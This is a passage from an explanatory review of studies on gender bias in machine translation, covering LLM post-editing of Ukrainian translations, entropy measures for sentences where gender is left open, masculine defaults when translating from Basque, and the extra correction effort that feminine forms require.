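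### Correction by a second model

Ivanovs and colleagues used a language model to edit translations without changing the translation model. They translated 810 English sentences into Ukrainian with OPUS-MT and mBART, combining 81 occupations with ten patterns such as "Anne is a …" and "I am a poor …". They then instructed Lapa LLM, an open model adapted to Ukrainian, to put the occupation in each translation into a given gender. They also tried gender tagging, which adds a label such as "female" to the English sentence. For this, they trained the translation models further on 1,287 labelled sentences.

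| Version | OPUS-MT: all | "Anne is a …" | "Anne is an experienced …" | mBART: all | "Anne is a …" | "Anne is an experienced …" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.4% | 13.6% | 37.0% | 81.8% | 42.0% | 58.0% |
| Gender tags | 77.6% | 19.8% | 4.9% | 77.5% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Edited by Lapa LLM | 84.6% | 79.0% | 58.0% | 86.9% | 82.7% | 70.4% |

The overall figures are misleading. Six of the ten patterns leave the gender open, and the scoring counts a masculine translation of these as correct, while two more are about "Tom". A system that made everybody masculine would therefore score 80%, more than the original OPUS-MT model or either model with tags. The researchers compare their results with the 41.3% that Microsoft's system scored in Ukrainian on WinoMT in 2019, but the tests are too different for the comparison to be useful. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026), in *Uncertainty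 Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, found that OPUS-MT scored only 45.3% for accuracy in Ukrainian on WinoMT.

The sentences about Anne are more informative. Tagging made most of them worse, possibly because 1,287 sentences were too few for the models to learn what the tags meant. Editing by Lapa LLM improved them greatly, but the program specified which gender to use, so Lapa LLM didn't have to identify it from the English sentence, which is the step where translation models fail. In practice, something else would have to identify the gender first, and a sentence with two people would need a separate instruction for each. Lapa LLM also left some edits incomplete, with a feminine adjective beside a masculine noun.

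### What debiasing does when the gender is open

Accuracy can't measure bias when a sentence leaves a person's gender open, because neither the masculine nor the feminine is wrong. Staliūnaitė and colleagues instead measured how much a model's translations vary. They had each model translate every sentence 128 times, choosing words partly at random, and computed an entropy for each set of translations. The entropy is zero if all the translations are the same and rises as they become less similar. An unbiased model's translations should vary more when the gender is open than when it is stated, because the model should use both the masculine and the feminine when either is possible.

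The tested models were OPUS-MT, OPUS-MT with hard debiasing, M2M100 and Tower+ 9B. Each cell of the table gives the entropy for WinoMT sentences with a stated gender, followed by the entropy for the versions with "they".

| Model | Spanish | French | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 1.23, 1.12 | 1.79, 1.43 | 1.96, 2.16 | 1.56, 1.68 |
| OPUS-MT, hard-debiased | 0.97, 0.89 | 1.21, 1.08 | 1.98, 2.15 | 1.05, 0.97 |
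| M2M100 | 1.79, 1.45 | 3.22, 2.78 | 2.05, 2.28 | 1.83, 2.29 |
| Tower+ 9B | 1.67, 1.82 | 2.72, 3.46 | 4.12, 4.85 | 3.15, 3.63 |

Only Tower+ varied more with "they" in all four languages. It was also the most accurate when the gender was stated, with 86.9% in Spanish and 75.8% in French. In Spanish and French, OPUS-MT and M2M100 varied between masculine and feminine when "she" contradicted the stereotype and tended to use only one gender when "they" left it open, which is the opposite of what a model should do.

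Hard debiasing changed accuracy by less than one point in every language, but its effects on open sentences varied more. In Russian, it reversed a difference that had been in the right direction, while in Ukrainian it hardly changed the average.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues report an improvement for Spanish and French. Their measure, the difference between the two entropies divided by their average, fell from 0.09 to 0.08 in Spanish and from 0.20 to 0.11 in French. But the translations of open sentences became less varied in both languages, when they should have become more varied. The measure improved only because variation in the other sentences fell even further, so it is hard to call this fairer treatment of people whose gender is open.

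The entropy also reflects differences in wording unrelated to gender, so its absolute size means little. Comparing two versions of the same model is safer, and such comparisons show fairly clearly that a gain in accuracy on stated gender doesn't predict what the model will do when the gender is unstated.

#### The masculine default in larger systems

Basque has no grammatical gender or gendered pronouns, so a Basque sentence almost always leaves a person's gender open. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested translations of 1,827 Basque sentences about occupations into Spanish and French. The systems tested were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Latxa, SalamandraTA 7B, MADLAD-400-3B, NLLB-200-3.3B, a Spanish–Basque model from the HiTZ research centre, and the online services Google Translate,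 Batua, Itzuli and Elia.

All the systems favoured masculine forms. The researchers compared the share of masculine translations with the share of men in each occupation in the Basque Country. Only 3.5% of housekeepers there are men, but about 85% of the Spanish translations were masculine, 24.4 times the share of men. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems consistently translated with feminine forms.

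GPT-5 followed the labour statistics most closely, with a correlation of 0.49 in Spanish, compared with 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. But a high correlation doesn't necessarily mean a good translation. If 96.5% of housekeepers are women, a system that always writes the feminine will usually be right, but it will still be guessing the gender of the person in the sentence. These results apply only to the versions tested.

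### Offering both forms

Wrong guesses about gender mainly disadvantage women. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) had 88 people, most of them professional translators, correct sentences from Google Translate so that they referred to a woman or to a man. When the English stated the gender, correcting 250 Italian sentences took 2 hours 58 minutes for the feminine versions and 2 hours 11 minutes for the masculine ones. When the English left the gender open, the times were 2 hours 38 minutes and 57 minutes, and 243 of the 250 feminine versions needed changes, compared with 70 of the masculine ones. The difference in time was therefore 47 minutes with a stated gender and 101 minutes without one.

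When the source doesn't specify a person's gender, showing the user both translations would avoid a guess. Staliūnaitė and colleagues recommend this but don't test it. The program that lists gendered variants for rescoring could supply the two forms, and the user would choose between them instead of the retrained model. The system would first have to detect that the gender is unspecified, since offering "el doctor" for a sentence with "she" would only add an error. The number of translations also doubles with each person of unknown gender, so two people require four and three require eight.

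A translator can sometimes avoid choosing a person's gender. In one test set that Staliūnaitė and colleagues used, an Italian sentence replaces "gli oratori" (the speakers, masculine) with a phrase meaning "the people who spoke before me". "Persone" (people) is grammatically feminine but can refer to anyone. Such rewording needs a suitable noun and may make the sentence longer. It is particularly difficult in Ukrainian, where, as Ivanovs and colleagues explain, a noun for a single person must be masculine or feminine.
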